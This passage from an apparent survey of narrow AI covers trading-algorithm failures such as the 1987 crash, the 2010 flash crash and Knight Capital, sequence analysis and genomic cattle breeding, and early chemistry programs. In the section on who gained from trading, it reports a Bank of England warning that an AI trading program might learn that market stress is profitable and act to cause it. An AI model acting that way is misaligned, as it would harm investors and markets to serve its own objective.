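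That study measured only one kind of opportunity. To measure sniping across a whole market, Aquilina and colleagues needed to know who had tried and failed, but order books record only successful orders and cancellations. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest companies during nine weeks in 2015. The researchers counted a race whenever several firms tried to trade or cancel orders at the same price at almost the same time and some failed.

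The 100 largest shares averaged 537 races a day each, roughly one a minute. The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

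The $5 billion figure is extrapolated from nine weeks in one country, so it could easily be far off. The results are consistent with the findings on autoquote, because programs can make trading much cheaper than clerks did and still leave it more expensive than it needs to be.

### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

In the 1980s many pension funds bought a strategy called portfolio insurance, which was supposed to limit their losses by selling shares as the market fell and buying them back as it rose. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million wants never to fall below $90 million, so it keeps four times its $10 million safety margin, or $40 million, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $4 million and its margin shrinks to $6 million. The rule now allows it only $24 million in shares, so it has to sell a third of the $36 million it still holds.

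That is sensible for one fund, but funds were hedging between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares this way, a member of the official inquiry recalls in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. When prices fell, the formulas triggered sales, which pushed prices down further and triggered more sales. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6%, still its worst day. US shares lost roughly $500 billion in value.

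The inquiry, a presidential commission under Nicholas Brady, found that selling by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds had encouraged aggressive traders to sell too, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). So only part of the selling came from formulas. A single group of mutual funds sold 17.5 million shares in the first half-hour, nearly three times as many as the programs that traded on gaps between share and futures prices. Share prices also fell sharply in Tokyo and London, where few funds used portfolio insurance. Portfolio insurance probably made the crash worse, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause.

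The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised to supply cash to the financial system, and no recession followed until 1990. The Dow took almost two years to regain its peak. In January 1988 the commission called for "circuit-breaker mechanisms" such as coordinated trading halts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). US exchanges introduced them that October. Today's circuit breakers pause share trading across the country when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, and end trading for the day at 20%. They halted trading four times in March 2020, as the covid pandemic spread.

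### The quant losses of August 2007

From 7 to 9 August 2007, funds that traded on statistical predictions suffered heavy losses, although the main US share indexes rose on the first two days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT reconstructed what happened by simulating a simple strategy that bought recent losers and sold recent winners. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7% over the three days and regained most of that on the fourth. Real funds often traded with borrowed money, which multiplied their losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost around 30% in a week, and the bank and other investors put in $3 billion to support it.

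Khandani and Lo suggested that one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Many other funds had learned similar patterns from similar data and so owned similar shares. The first fund's sales lowered the value of the others' holdings, and some of them sold too. The funds had made thousands of small bets, but these were similar enough to lose money together. Funds that kept their holdings recovered much of the money within days, while those that sold did not.

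No one outside the trade had much reason to notice, and no specific rule followed.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. The company's execution program was set to trade at 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. The rule relies on the assumption that heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

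That afternoon, high-frequency traders, the fastest and most active firms, bought some of the contracts and began to trade them among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in about 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading increased the amount the selling program was supposed to sell. If total volume had continued at that pace for a full minute, the program's 9% share would have been roughly 20,000 contracts.

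E-mini prices fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago exchange's safety system then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover, rising 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Some individual shares moved much further. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some as low as a penny, because market makers had left token quotes in the order book that they never expected anyone to use. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

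*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts at each price just before it moved. The study used confidential records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, so outside researchers can't check its findings. It classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts in total, and as prices fell they managed their holdings much as they had on the earlier days. US authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and "spoofing" in 2016, though how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

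The market-wide circuit breakers introduced in 1988 did not trip during the flash crash of May 2010. Regulators added trading pauses for individual shares, later replaced them with limits on how far a share's price can move within a few minutes, and banned token quotes, which were posted at prices far from the market and not meant to be traded on. They also ordered a single record of all US share orders, because they had needed nearly five months to reconstruct half an hour of trading. Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes shake some investors' confidence but probably have little effect on how well markets allocate money.

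### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012 it began using new order-routing software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function. The eighth server still had that function, so the setting activated it, and the function kept sending orders even after it had filled them.

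Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, according to an order the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued the following year. Knight lost over $460 million. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the affected shares, so Knight bore nearly all of the loss. Investors rescued it within a week, and a rival took it over in 2013.

Since 2010, the SEC had required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders, and it fined Knight $12 million for breaking that requirement. In 2014 it adopted stricter technology standards for exchanges and other important trading systems, although these didn't cover most brokers.

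Marcus's argument that a machine need not be clever to do damage fits Knight, though the damage fell mostly on Knight's own shareholders. In the other three cases, the harm came from many traders responding to each other, and making the programs much cleverer would not necessarily have made them safer. None of the four failures changed how society works. The crash of 1987 did the most damage, and people did much of the selling in it.

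### Who gained, and could markets go back?

Trading programs took over judging how to carry out a large order, what price to quote, and which way a price was likely to move soon. They didn't decide how much a pension fund should save or whether a company deserved to raise money. Investors in large companies gained from narrower spreads, and the fastest firms gained most from races to trade first, while floor brokers and slower market makers lost out.

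Good employment figures are scarce. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2017 that Goldman Sachs's New York desk for trading US shares had shrunk from 600 traders in 2000 to two, with 200 computer engineers running the programs that replaced the others. That was one desk at one bank, and some of the work may have moved elsewhere. Still, the NYSE closed its floor for two months in 2020 because of the pandemic and kept trading electronically, which suggests the market no longer needs people on the floor.

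The share of trading that is now automated is also hard to establish. Hendershott and colleagues put it at about a third of US volume when they wrote, but they couldn't see directly whether a program had generated a particular order. In markets that are almost entirely electronic, the difference between programs that follow written rules and those that learn may matter more. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI might lead many firms to take similar positions and sell together under stress, much as the quants did in 2007. It also said a program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

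Algorithmic trading disrupted markets very thoroughly, but it falls short of narrow transformation because people could undo the change. Nobody could handle today's orders by hand, but much of the volume exists only because programs trade with each other. Exchanges could also slow trading without bringing back human brokers. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, for example, matched orders in batches every few seconds until 2020. A return to trading floors would mean wider spreads and slower trades, which investors put up with for most of the twentieth century.

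The effects outside finance are mostly indirect. Cheaper trading may make it slightly easier for companies to raise money, and anyone with a pension pays a little less for trades. These savings must be weighed against what finance as a whole costs the economy. People in other industries could build little on the programs, because a method for getting to the front of an exchange's queue has few other uses.

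## Sequence analysis and genomic breeding in genetics

The programs that made large-scale genetics possible were mostly free to academic researchers, who also shared their data. Trading firms, by contrast, keep their programs secret because a profitable method is worth less once rivals have it. One genetics program finds similar genes, another estimates how likely each letter of a DNA sequence is to be wrong, and others join short fragments into a whole genome. Dairy breeders later combined DNA data with decades of milk records to predict which newborn bulls would have the most profitable daughters.

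### Finding similar sequences

DNA is a long chain of chemical units of four kinds, written A, C, G and T, and a gene is usually a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a protein. Genes that descend from the same ancestor often have similar sequences and do similar work, so a biologist can guess what an unfamiliar gene does by finding a relative that others have studied. In 1983, for instance, two research groups noticed that a protein from a monkey cancer virus closely matched a human protein that makes cells divide, which suggested how the virus caused tumours.

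An exact search compares every letter of the new sequence with every letter in a database. (The letters of a protein are its amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds.) For a protein of 300 letters and a database of 10 million, that means 3 billion comparisons. Much of this work is unnecessary because biologists generally care only about the best matches, as *Levenshtein Distance, Sequence Comparison and Biological Database Search* points out. BLAST, the Basic Local Alignment Search Tool, which Stephen Altschul and colleagues published in 1990, avoids most of it:

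1. BLAST cuts the new sequence into short overlapping words. In an example from *A Systolic Array-Based FPGA Parallel Architecture for the BLAST Algorithm*, the protein sequence PQGEFGVY contains six three-letter words, from PQG to GVY.
2. It finds the places in the database where one of these words, or a very similar one, occurs.
3. It extends each match in both directions, adding points for similar letters and subtracting points for dissimilar ones, and stops when the score falls too far.

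The disadvantage is that BLAST can miss a distant relative that has no such word in common with the new sequence.

A large database also contains many matches that mean nothing. BLAST therefore reports an E-value, the number of matches at least as good that a search of that size would produce by chance:

E = m × n × 2^(−S)

Here m is the length of the new sequence, n is the length of the database, and S is the score in standard units called bits. In the search above, a match with a score of 30 has an E-value of about 3, so it is probably a coincidence. A score of 40 gives an E-value of about 0.003, so the match is probably a real relative.

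According to *A BLAST from the past*, BLAST's two main advantages over FASTA, its chief competitor, were speed and these statistics. By January 2024, other publications had cited the 1990 paper more than 109,000 times.

### How far to trust each letter

Sequencing machines of the 1990s recorded a DNA fragment as a row of coloured peaks, with one colour for each letter. Where peaks overlapped or faded, technicians often had to inspect them by eye. Phred, a program that Brent Ewing, Phil Green and colleagues published in 1998, read the letters from the peaks and estimated the chance that each was wrong.

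Phred first predicts evenly spaced positions for the peaks, then matches the observed peaks to them, as *Cloning, analysis and functional annotation of expressed sequence tags from the Earthworm Eisenia fetida* describes. To estimate how likely each letter is to be wrong, it measures four features of the peaks and looks up in a table how often letters with similar features were wrong in the past. For newer machines, *Estimating Phred scores of Illumina base calls by logistic regression and sparse modeling* replaces this table with logistic regression, which lenders also use to estimate the risk of default.

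Phred turns the error probability p into a quality score:

Q = −10 log₁₀ p

If a letter has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, log₁₀ p is −3 and Q is 30. A score of 20 means one chance in 100, so a fragment of 500 letters that all score 20 will contain about five errors.

These scores let a computer settle disagreements between fragments that a person previously had to resolve. If one fragment has an A with a score of 10 where another has a G with a score of 40, the A has a 10% chance of being wrong and the G only a 0.01% chance, so the computer keeps the G.

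### Joining the fragments

No machine of that period could read more than about a thousand letters at a time, and a human genome has about 3 billion. Laboratories therefore broke many copies of the genome at random places, sequenced the pieces, and used a program called an assembler to find overlaps. For example:

- GATTACAG
- ACAGGCT
- GCTTAAC

The first two fragments overlap at ACAG and the last two at GCT, so together they make GATTACAGGCTTAAC.

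Because the fragments come from random places, some parts of the genome appear in many fragments and others in none. If the fragments contain c times as many letters as the genome, they miss a fraction of about e^(−c) of it. One-fold coverage misses 37% of the genome, and six-fold coverage misses 0.25%, or about 7 million letters of a human genome.

Six-fold coverage with fragments of 550 letters takes about 33 million fragments, which form more than 500 trillion possible pairs, too many for even a computer to compare in full. So assemblers, like BLAST, first look for short words that two fragments share. Gene Myers, one of BLAST's creators, later led the assembly of the human genome at the company Celera.

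Repeated sequences cause most of the difficulty in genome assembly. If the genome contains two identical stretches longer than a fragment, an assembler can't determine which copy a fragment came from and may join the wrong pieces. The first drafts of the human genome, published in 2001, had many gaps for this reason. An international consortium filled the last 8% or so of the genome only in 2022, using machines that could read much longer fragments.

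### Software or cheaper machines?

The National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what the US laboratories it funds spend on sequencing. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law for computer chips, it would have been over $70,000 in 2022.

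Better software can't explain most of this fall in sequencing costs. BLAST, phred and large-scale assembly all existed by 2001, when NHGRI's official cost series begins. The cost of sequencing a genome then dropped from about $3 million in January 2008 to about $750,000 later that year, as laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once. NHGRI leaves out the cost of assembling sequences, interpreting them and developing new software, so its figures mostly measure chemistry, equipment and labour.

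The cost figures also understate how much the new machines depended on earlier software. The machines that became dominant after 2008 typically read only 75 to 150 letters at a time, which made assembly harder, so laboratories matched the fragments to an already assembled human genome. NHGRI assumes in its figures since 2008 that such a reference genome is available, and notes that a species without one would need more sequencing. The $500 genome costs so little partly because earlier researchers had already done the expensive assembly.

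Biologists needed both cheap sequencing and software, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit. Even excellent programs would have had few genomes to work on if sequencing had stayed expensive, and nobody could have used the billions of fragments from the machines without those programs.

### Judging a bull by his daughters

A dairy bull produces no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters' milk yield. *Genomic Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Wiggans, Cole and colleagues, 2017) describes how bulls entered a testing programme at about one year old. Farmers used their semen, then waited for calves to be born and for the female calves to grow up and produce milk. A bull was at least five years old before his semen could go on the market based on these results.

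Computers already did much of the work of evaluating cattle for breeding. Since 1989, US geneticists had used a statistical model that evaluated all bulls and cows together and accounted for how they were related, according to Guinan (2021) in *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle in the U.S.* But no model could identify which of two young brothers had inherited the better genes, because their parents' average genetic merit is the same for both, even though each brother gets a different random half of each parent's DNA.

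### A weighted sum over thousands of markers

Theo Meuwissen, Ben Hayes and Mike Goddard proposed a way to tell the brothers apart in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps* (2001). They suggested using markers, positions where DNA varies between animals, across the whole genome. An animal usually inherits a marker together with the genes beside it, so the marker can help predict a trait even if it has no effect itself. The estimated merit of a bull is

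merit = x₁b₁ + x₂b₂ + … + xₙbₙ

where x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that he has of one version of a marker, and b is the estimated effect of each copy. Suppose three markers have effects of +$12, −$5 and +$3 on a daughter's lifetime profit. A bull with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 24 − 5 = +$19. The US evaluation used 78,964 markers by 2022, according to Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*.

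Estimating the effects is harder than adding them up. US researchers first tested the method on just over 5,000 Holstein bulls (the main American dairy breed), using far more markers than bulls. Ordinary regression then has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly, most of them useless for predicting new calves. One solution is to choose the effects that make the following sum as small as possible:

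Σ(actual merit − predicted merit)² + λ × Σb²

The first part penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights, so a marker gets a large weight only if the records of many bulls support it. The number λ sets how strong that support must be.

Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard tested several methods on a simulated population. When they kept only the markers that seemed to have the biggest effects, the correlation between predicted and true merit was 0.32. A method equivalent to the formula above reached 0.73. The best method, which allowed some parts of the genome to have much larger effects than others, reached 0.85.

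The idea was not practical until genetic data became cheap. The cattle genome project had produced about 2.3 million candidate markers, but preliminary tests confirmed only around 40% of them, so researchers used new sequencing machines to find better ones. Wiggans and colleagues report that a chip with 54,001 markers went on sale in December 2007. Official US genomic evaluations for Holsteins and Jerseys followed in January 2009.

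*Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* calls genomic selection "the crowning achievement of the statistical perspective on genomics in animal breeding". Because genomic selection is a form of regression, it counts as narrow AI only under a broad definition like the one used here. A definition without regression would leave out one of the clearest cases of a single prediction reorganising an industry.

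The predictions passed a demanding test in which Wiggans and colleagues compared evaluations of young bulls from August 2011 with the records of the bulls' daughters up to December 2014. The table shows how much of the variation in the daughters' results each method explained.

| Trait | Parents' average | Genomic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 28% | 57% |
| Protein yield | 31% | 51% |
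| Fat as a share of milk | 25% | 73% |
| Length of productive life | 27% | 47% |
| Daughters' pregnancy rate | 17% | 30% |

Genomic evaluations did better on every trait in the study, though they tended to be slightly too optimistic. They overestimated milk yield, for example, by an average of 73 kilograms.

### The breeder's equation

Even so, a genomic evaluation is usually less accurate than a test on many daughters. It can still lead to faster improvement because of the breeder's equation:

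yearly gain = i × r × σ / L

- i is the selection intensity, which measures how far the chosen parents are above average, in standard deviations of estimated merit.
- r is the accuracy, the correlation between estimated and true merit.
- σ is the standard deviation of true genetic merit among the candidates.
- L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born.

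In an illustrative case, i is 2 and σ is $200. With daughter testing, r is 0.85 and L is 6.5 years, so yearly gain is 2 × 0.85 × 200 / 6.5, or about $52. With genomic selection, r falls to 0.70 and L to 2.5 years, so yearly gain is 2 × 0.70 × 200 / 2.5, or $112. The lower accuracy reduces the yearly gain by 18%, but the shorter interval multiplies it by 2.6, so the gain slightly more than doubles.

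Breeders could always have shortened the generation interval by using untested young bulls, but they would have had to judge each bull by the average of his parents' estimated genetic merit. If every generation did the same, those estimates would have relied on information from increasingly distant ancestors. Genomic selection let breeders estimate the genetic differences between brothers while they were still calves.

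### What happened to American cattle

García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle*, used the national dairy database to see what happened after the change. The average age of the fathers of bulls fell from about seven years to under two and a half, close to the illustrative case. The researchers estimated that yearly genetic gain rose by about 50% to 100% for milk, fat and protein yields, and three- to fourfold for fertility, length of productive life and udder health, which depend less on genes and are hard to judge from a few daughters.

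The interval did not shrink as much for other parents. Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit of US Dairy Cattle*, give figures for four groups: fathers of bulls, mothers of bulls, fathers of cows and mothers of cows. Between 2006–2010 and 2011–2016, the interval for fathers of Holstein bulls fell from 6.6 to 3.1 years, but the interval for mothers of cows fell only from 3.7 to 3.5. To estimate yearly gain, their method adds up how far the chosen parents in each group exceed the average, then divides by the sum of the four intervals. Applied to their five- and six-year averages, it gives these results for "net merit", an index of lifetime profit:

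| Breed | Yearly gain, 2006–2010 | Yearly gain, 2011–2016 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | $40 | $87 | 115% |
| Jersey | $32 | $58 | 81% |
| Brown Swiss | $23 | $28 | 22% |

The Holstein result is close to the illustrative case, but for partly different reasons. Shorter generation intervals alone would have raised the gain by 41%. The rest came from a 53% rise in how far the chosen parents exceeded the average. Breeding companies can now test tens of thousands of bulls, up from only a few thousand, according to eXtension's *Genomic Selection Has Changed Dairy Sire Selection*. They can also choose mothers more accurately.

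Some of this improvement might have happened without genomic selection. Wiggans and Carrillo report that the net merit of Holstein bulls on the market rose by $13 a year in 2000–2004, $40 in 2005–2009 and $85 since 2011, so the rate had already tripled before genomic selection could have had much effect. But Brown Swiss improved much less than the other two breeds, and its generation intervals also fell less. This suggests genomic selection caused a good part of the increase, although there were also far fewer Brown Swiss animals on which to train the predictions.

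Guinan also objects that a calculation based on four groups of parents assumes a closed population and describes elite herds better than ordinary farms, which buy semen from outside. The doubling therefore probably overstates what the average farmer has experienced so far.

A shorter generation interval doesn't guarantee a proportional increase in yearly genetic gain. In *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019), the interval for French Holstein bulls halved, but yearly gain rose by only 33%. By the breeder's equation, the gain per generation must have fallen by about a third. Yearly gain rose by 50% in Montbéliarde and 71% in Normande, two other French breeds.

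*How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (Cole, 2025) reports that the US dairy database now has over 10 million genotypes (records of an animal's markers), more than 90% of them from females. This surprised many geneticists, who had expected only breeding companies to test animals, mainly bulls. Farmers test young cows to decide which should produce the next generation of milkers and which should be bred to beef bulls for more valuable calves.

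Generation intervals are now close to their biological minimum. Farmers can keep the faster rate of improvement, but they can't double it again by shortening the intervals further without new laboratory methods of reproduction.

### Inbreeding and other costs

When many farmers choose the same few bulls, more calves have related parents. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection in North American Holstein cattle* reports that the average share of the genome that animals had inherited in identical copies from both parents rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016. Halving the generation interval doubles the inbreeding added each year, even if each generation adds the same amount as before.

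*Genomic Analysis of Inbreeding Depression on Productive Traits in Rubia Galega Beef Cattle Breed* cites an estimate that each extra percentage point of inbreeding in Holsteins is associated with 1.72 more days between calving and the next pregnancy. The rise from 12% to 15% would therefore add about five days. That delay matters, but earlier selection for milk did much more harm. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that between 1964 and 2004, milk yield rose by 79% while the time cows took to conceive grew by about 30 days. Genomic selection has helped to reverse the genetic decline in fertility, because breeders can now select for fertility effectively.

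The larger risk may be to future progress. Inbreeding reduces genetic variation, the σ in the breeder's equation, and leaves breeders with fewer options if they later want cows with other traits, such as heat tolerance. Guinan notes that Doublet's French study found faster loss of diversity in Holsteins but not in Montbéliarde or Normande cattle.

Genotypes also help breeders avoid some of the harm. Suppose 4% of the chromosomes in a breed carry a particular stretch of DNA. About 160 in every 100,000 calves should inherit two copies. If no living calf has two copies, the stretch probably contains a mutation that kills embryos, and farmers can avoid mating two carriers. Wiggans and Carrillo list 27 harmful conditions that US evaluations reported by 2022.

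The predictions also depend on farmers continuing to measure milk. Markers and genes slowly separate as chromosomes recombine over the generations, so geneticists have to keep re-estimating the markers' effects from new milk records. Wiggans and colleagues warn that genomic prediction has made milk recording seem less valuable to farmers, which could eventually make the predictions worse.

### Adam, the robot scientist

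A research group in Wales tried to automate a whole cycle of experiments, rather than a single estimate as in genomic selection. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that worked out the functions of yeast genes. The system chose an experiment, a robot carried it out, and the system used the result to choose the next one. It reached a given accuracy at about a third of the cost of always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random. Biologists already knew the functions of the genes in this test.

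A larger machine, Adam, looked for new results. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain chemical reactions but not which genes made the enzymes responsible. For each reaction, Adam worked as follows:

1. It found genes for a similar enzyme in other species and searched for yeast genes with similar sequences.
2. It grew yeast strains that lacked a candidate gene, with and without chemicals related to the reaction.
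3. It compared their growth with that of normal yeast and judged whether the difference fitted the hypothesis.

In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King and colleagues report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12 for which they knew of no earlier evidence. A literature search showed that other researchers had already found strong evidence for six more, which were missing from the database Adam used. The team also checked some of Adam's conclusions by hand, using more direct methods.

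Adam comes closer than BLAST to Karnofsky's idea of a system that generates and tests hypotheses. But it could do this work only because nearly every experiment measured the same thing, how fast yeast grew. It couldn't have studied a mouse, or even a yeast gene that had no visible effect on growth. Ross King's group later built Eve, a robot for drug discovery. Adam itself seems to have changed the practice of genetics very little, whereas a large share of geneticists used BLAST.

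### From DeepBind to AlphaGenome

Most human DNA doesn't code for proteins, but some of that DNA controls when genes are active, partly because proteins attach to particular short sequences in it. In 2015, Babak Alipanahi, Brendan Frey and colleagues published DeepBind, which used neural networks to predict where a given protein would attach.

A DeepBind network slides filters along a DNA sequence. Each filter gives a weight to every letter at each of several positions, so a filter for TGACT scores highest wherever that sequence appears and somewhat lower where one letter differs. The network combines the best scores to predict how strongly a protein will attach to the DNA, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit laboratory measurements. A researcher can then change one letter in the input sequence and see whether the predicted attachment gets weaker, which may help explain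 how a mutation causes disease.

DeepBind was extremely narrow, consisting of 927 separately trained models, each generally for one protein and one type of experiment. Its successors have combined many such tasks. Enformer, which DeepMind and the biotechnology company Calico released in 2021, predicted thousands of laboratory measurements from nearly 200,000 DNA letters. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind announced in June 2025, takes up to a million letters and predicts, among other things, how active genes are, how cells cut and join their RNA copies, and where proteins attach. According to DeepMind, it matched or beat the best competing models in 24 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations.

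These tests compare predictions with laboratory data and genetic studies, so they don't show whether patients are better off. DeepMind said that AlphaGenome still had difficulty with control sequences more than 100,000 DNA letters from the gene they affect, and that the company had not validated the model for predictions about individual genomes.

Evo 2 (2025), from the Arc Institute, is broader in another way because it learned from the DNA of bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life. It was trained to predict the next letter of DNA, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and write new DNA sequences. Both systems cover far more of genetics than DeepBind did, but neither can run an experiment or do much outside biology. Predicting protein shapes, as AlphaFold does, is a separate task.

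### Who gained, and could they go back?

Dairy breeders came to rely on genomic selection to identify which young animals had inherited the best genes, but people still decide what counts as best. The US net merit index, for example, gives each trait an economic weight, which officials and breeders revise as prices and priorities change.

Breeding companies no longer have to wait for a bull's daughters to be tested before they sell his semen, and the farms that tested daughters for them have lost much of that role. Farms that supply young bulls have had to specialise further to compete. For the first few years, until May 2013, only the artificial insemination companies could have bulls evaluated, in return for helping to pay for the original data.

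Farmers gained from more profitable cows. In an example from Cole, cows in a genetically superior herd each earn $894 more over their lifetime, and the cost of producing 100 pounds of milk falls from $21.64 to $20.50. That is a large genetic difference, but at the recent rate bulls improve by about that much in a little over five years. Because many farms sell milk as a commodity, buyers probably get part of the saving through lower prices.

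Without genomic selection, dairy breeders could return to judging bulls by testing their daughters. Improvement would slow to perhaps half its present rate, but milk production would continue and most of the genetic gains already made would remain. So although genomic selection has disrupted dairy breeding about as thoroughly as any single prediction could, the change is still reversible in practice.

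Sequence analysis is a stronger example of narrow transformation than credit scoring. Banks could go back to loan officers, who are slower and less accurate than credit scores, but no number of people could assemble a human genome from 33 million fragments by hand. Without sequence analysis programs, biologists would have to give up most of genomics and the genetic tests and treatments that depend on it, a loss the field could not accept. Sequencing machines also helped make these advances possible.

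Breeders of pigs, chickens and beef cattle also use genomic selection, although species with short generations benefit mainly from better accuracy, according to *Comparison of analyses of the QTLMAS XII common dataset*. Researchers in human medicine use a similar weighted sum, the polygenic score, to estimate inherited risks of disease. But few industries had the advantages of dairy farming, which had decades of records on millions of related animals, frozen semen from old bulls with known daughters, and a wait of several years that a prediction could remove.

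Sequence analysis has had wider effects, as the first weeks of the covid pandemic showed. In January 2020, Chinese researchers assembled the genome of an unknown virus from fragments of genetic material in a patient's lung fluid. They compared it with known sequences and found that it was related to the virus that causes SARS. They published the sequence online, and vaccine developers abroad started designing vaccines within days, before they had a sample of the virus.

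## Automated methods in chemistry and drug discovery

Researchers designed the first covid vaccines within days, but testing them took most of 2020. They had to give doses to tens of thousands of volunteers and wait until enough of them caught the disease. Drug companies have had the same problem for decades. Programs have become better at choosing molecules and planning how to make them, but trials on people have stayed slow and hard to predict. Narrow AI has its steadiest record in chemistry in chemical plants, where a better valve setting improves production within minutes.

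### How DENDRAL worked out a structure

A mass spectrometer breaks up the molecules of a sample and records the masses of the charged fragments. Chemists use these masses to work out how the original molecule's atoms fitted together. In 1965, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began work at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program to automate this reasoning. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg explain that DENDRAL took the mass spectrum, plus the chemical formula and a second kind of spectrum if chemists had them, and produced a diagram of the molecule.

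Suppose a molecule has a mass of 86 and the formula C₅H₁₀O, and its spectrum has peaks at 43, 58 and 71. In simplified form, the program would go through three steps:

1. It looks for signs of a familiar chemical group. A ketone has a carbon atom and an oxygen atom (CO, mass 28) between two carbon chains, and it tends to break on one side of the CO or the other. The fragment from either break can keep the CO, so the masses of the two possible fragments add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28. Here 43 + 71 = 86 + 28, so the program considers only ketones and skips the alcohols, ethers and other molecules with the same formula.
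2. It lists every ketone that fits the formula. There are three: pentan-2-one, pentan-3-one and 3-methylbutan-2-one.
3. It predicts a spectrum for each one and compares it with the real spectrum. Pentan-3-one is symmetrical and would have a peak at 57 instead of peaks at 43 and 71. The other two both fit those peaks, but only pentan-2-one has a chain long enough to rearrange and leave a fragment of mass 58, so it is the best explanation.

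The first step saves a great deal of work on larger molecules. Just 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can be connected in 366,319 ways. The method that Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum describe could list every possible structure without repeats, but only for molecules without rings, and most drugs contain rings. Later versions could handle some molecules with rings.

In *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (1969), the same three researchers attributed much of DENDRAL's power to the chemical knowledge they had put into it. Other programmers applied this lesson, and DENDRAL became a model for expert systems in many fields, including the mortgage programs of the 1990s. Its direct effect on chemistry was much smaller. Chemists today usually identify a known compound by having a computer compare its spectrum with a library of recorded ones, which requires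 far less reasoning.

### Planning a synthesis backwards

A chemist can know a molecule's structure without knowing how to make it. The Harvard chemist Elias Corey taught students to start from the target, ask which reaction could have produced it as the last step, and then do the same for each ingredient until they reached chemicals they could buy. Aspirin, an easy case, contains a group that chemists can attach with acetic anhydride. Removing that group on paper leaves salicylic acid. Both chemicals are cheap to buy, so the plan is complete after one step.

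Harder targets need many steps, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with each one. If every molecule along the way has 20 plausible last steps, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible six-step sequences. The program that Corey and Todd Wipke published in 1969 kept the search manageable by leaving much of the choice to a chemist. The chemist drew the target, the program displayed molecules it might be made from, and the chemist picked which to pursue. Corey claimed that any chemist could use the program after one minute's practice, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Two Men Here Decode Molecule Using Computers* (1969).

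Historians and chemists give different impressions of how well the program's successor, LHASA, did. The review *Computer-assisted design of organic synthesis* calls it the predominant system and describes groups of chemical companies working to improve such programs. Hepler-Smith (2018), in *A Way of Thinking Backwards*, writes that LHASA was never widely used. Both may be right, because a company can pay for a program that its chemists rarely use.

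The programs' errors probably put many chemists off. People had to write each reaction rule by hand, along with its exceptions, because a reaction meant to change one part of a molecule may ruin another. If each step a program suggests has an 80% chance of working, a ten-step plan has only about an 11% chance. Chemists did adopt the project's drawing software. Corey (1989), in *Logic of Chemical Synthesis*, notes that a member of his laboratory adapted the laboratory's 1960s graphics program for the Macintosh as ChemDraw, which became a standard tool for drawing molecules.

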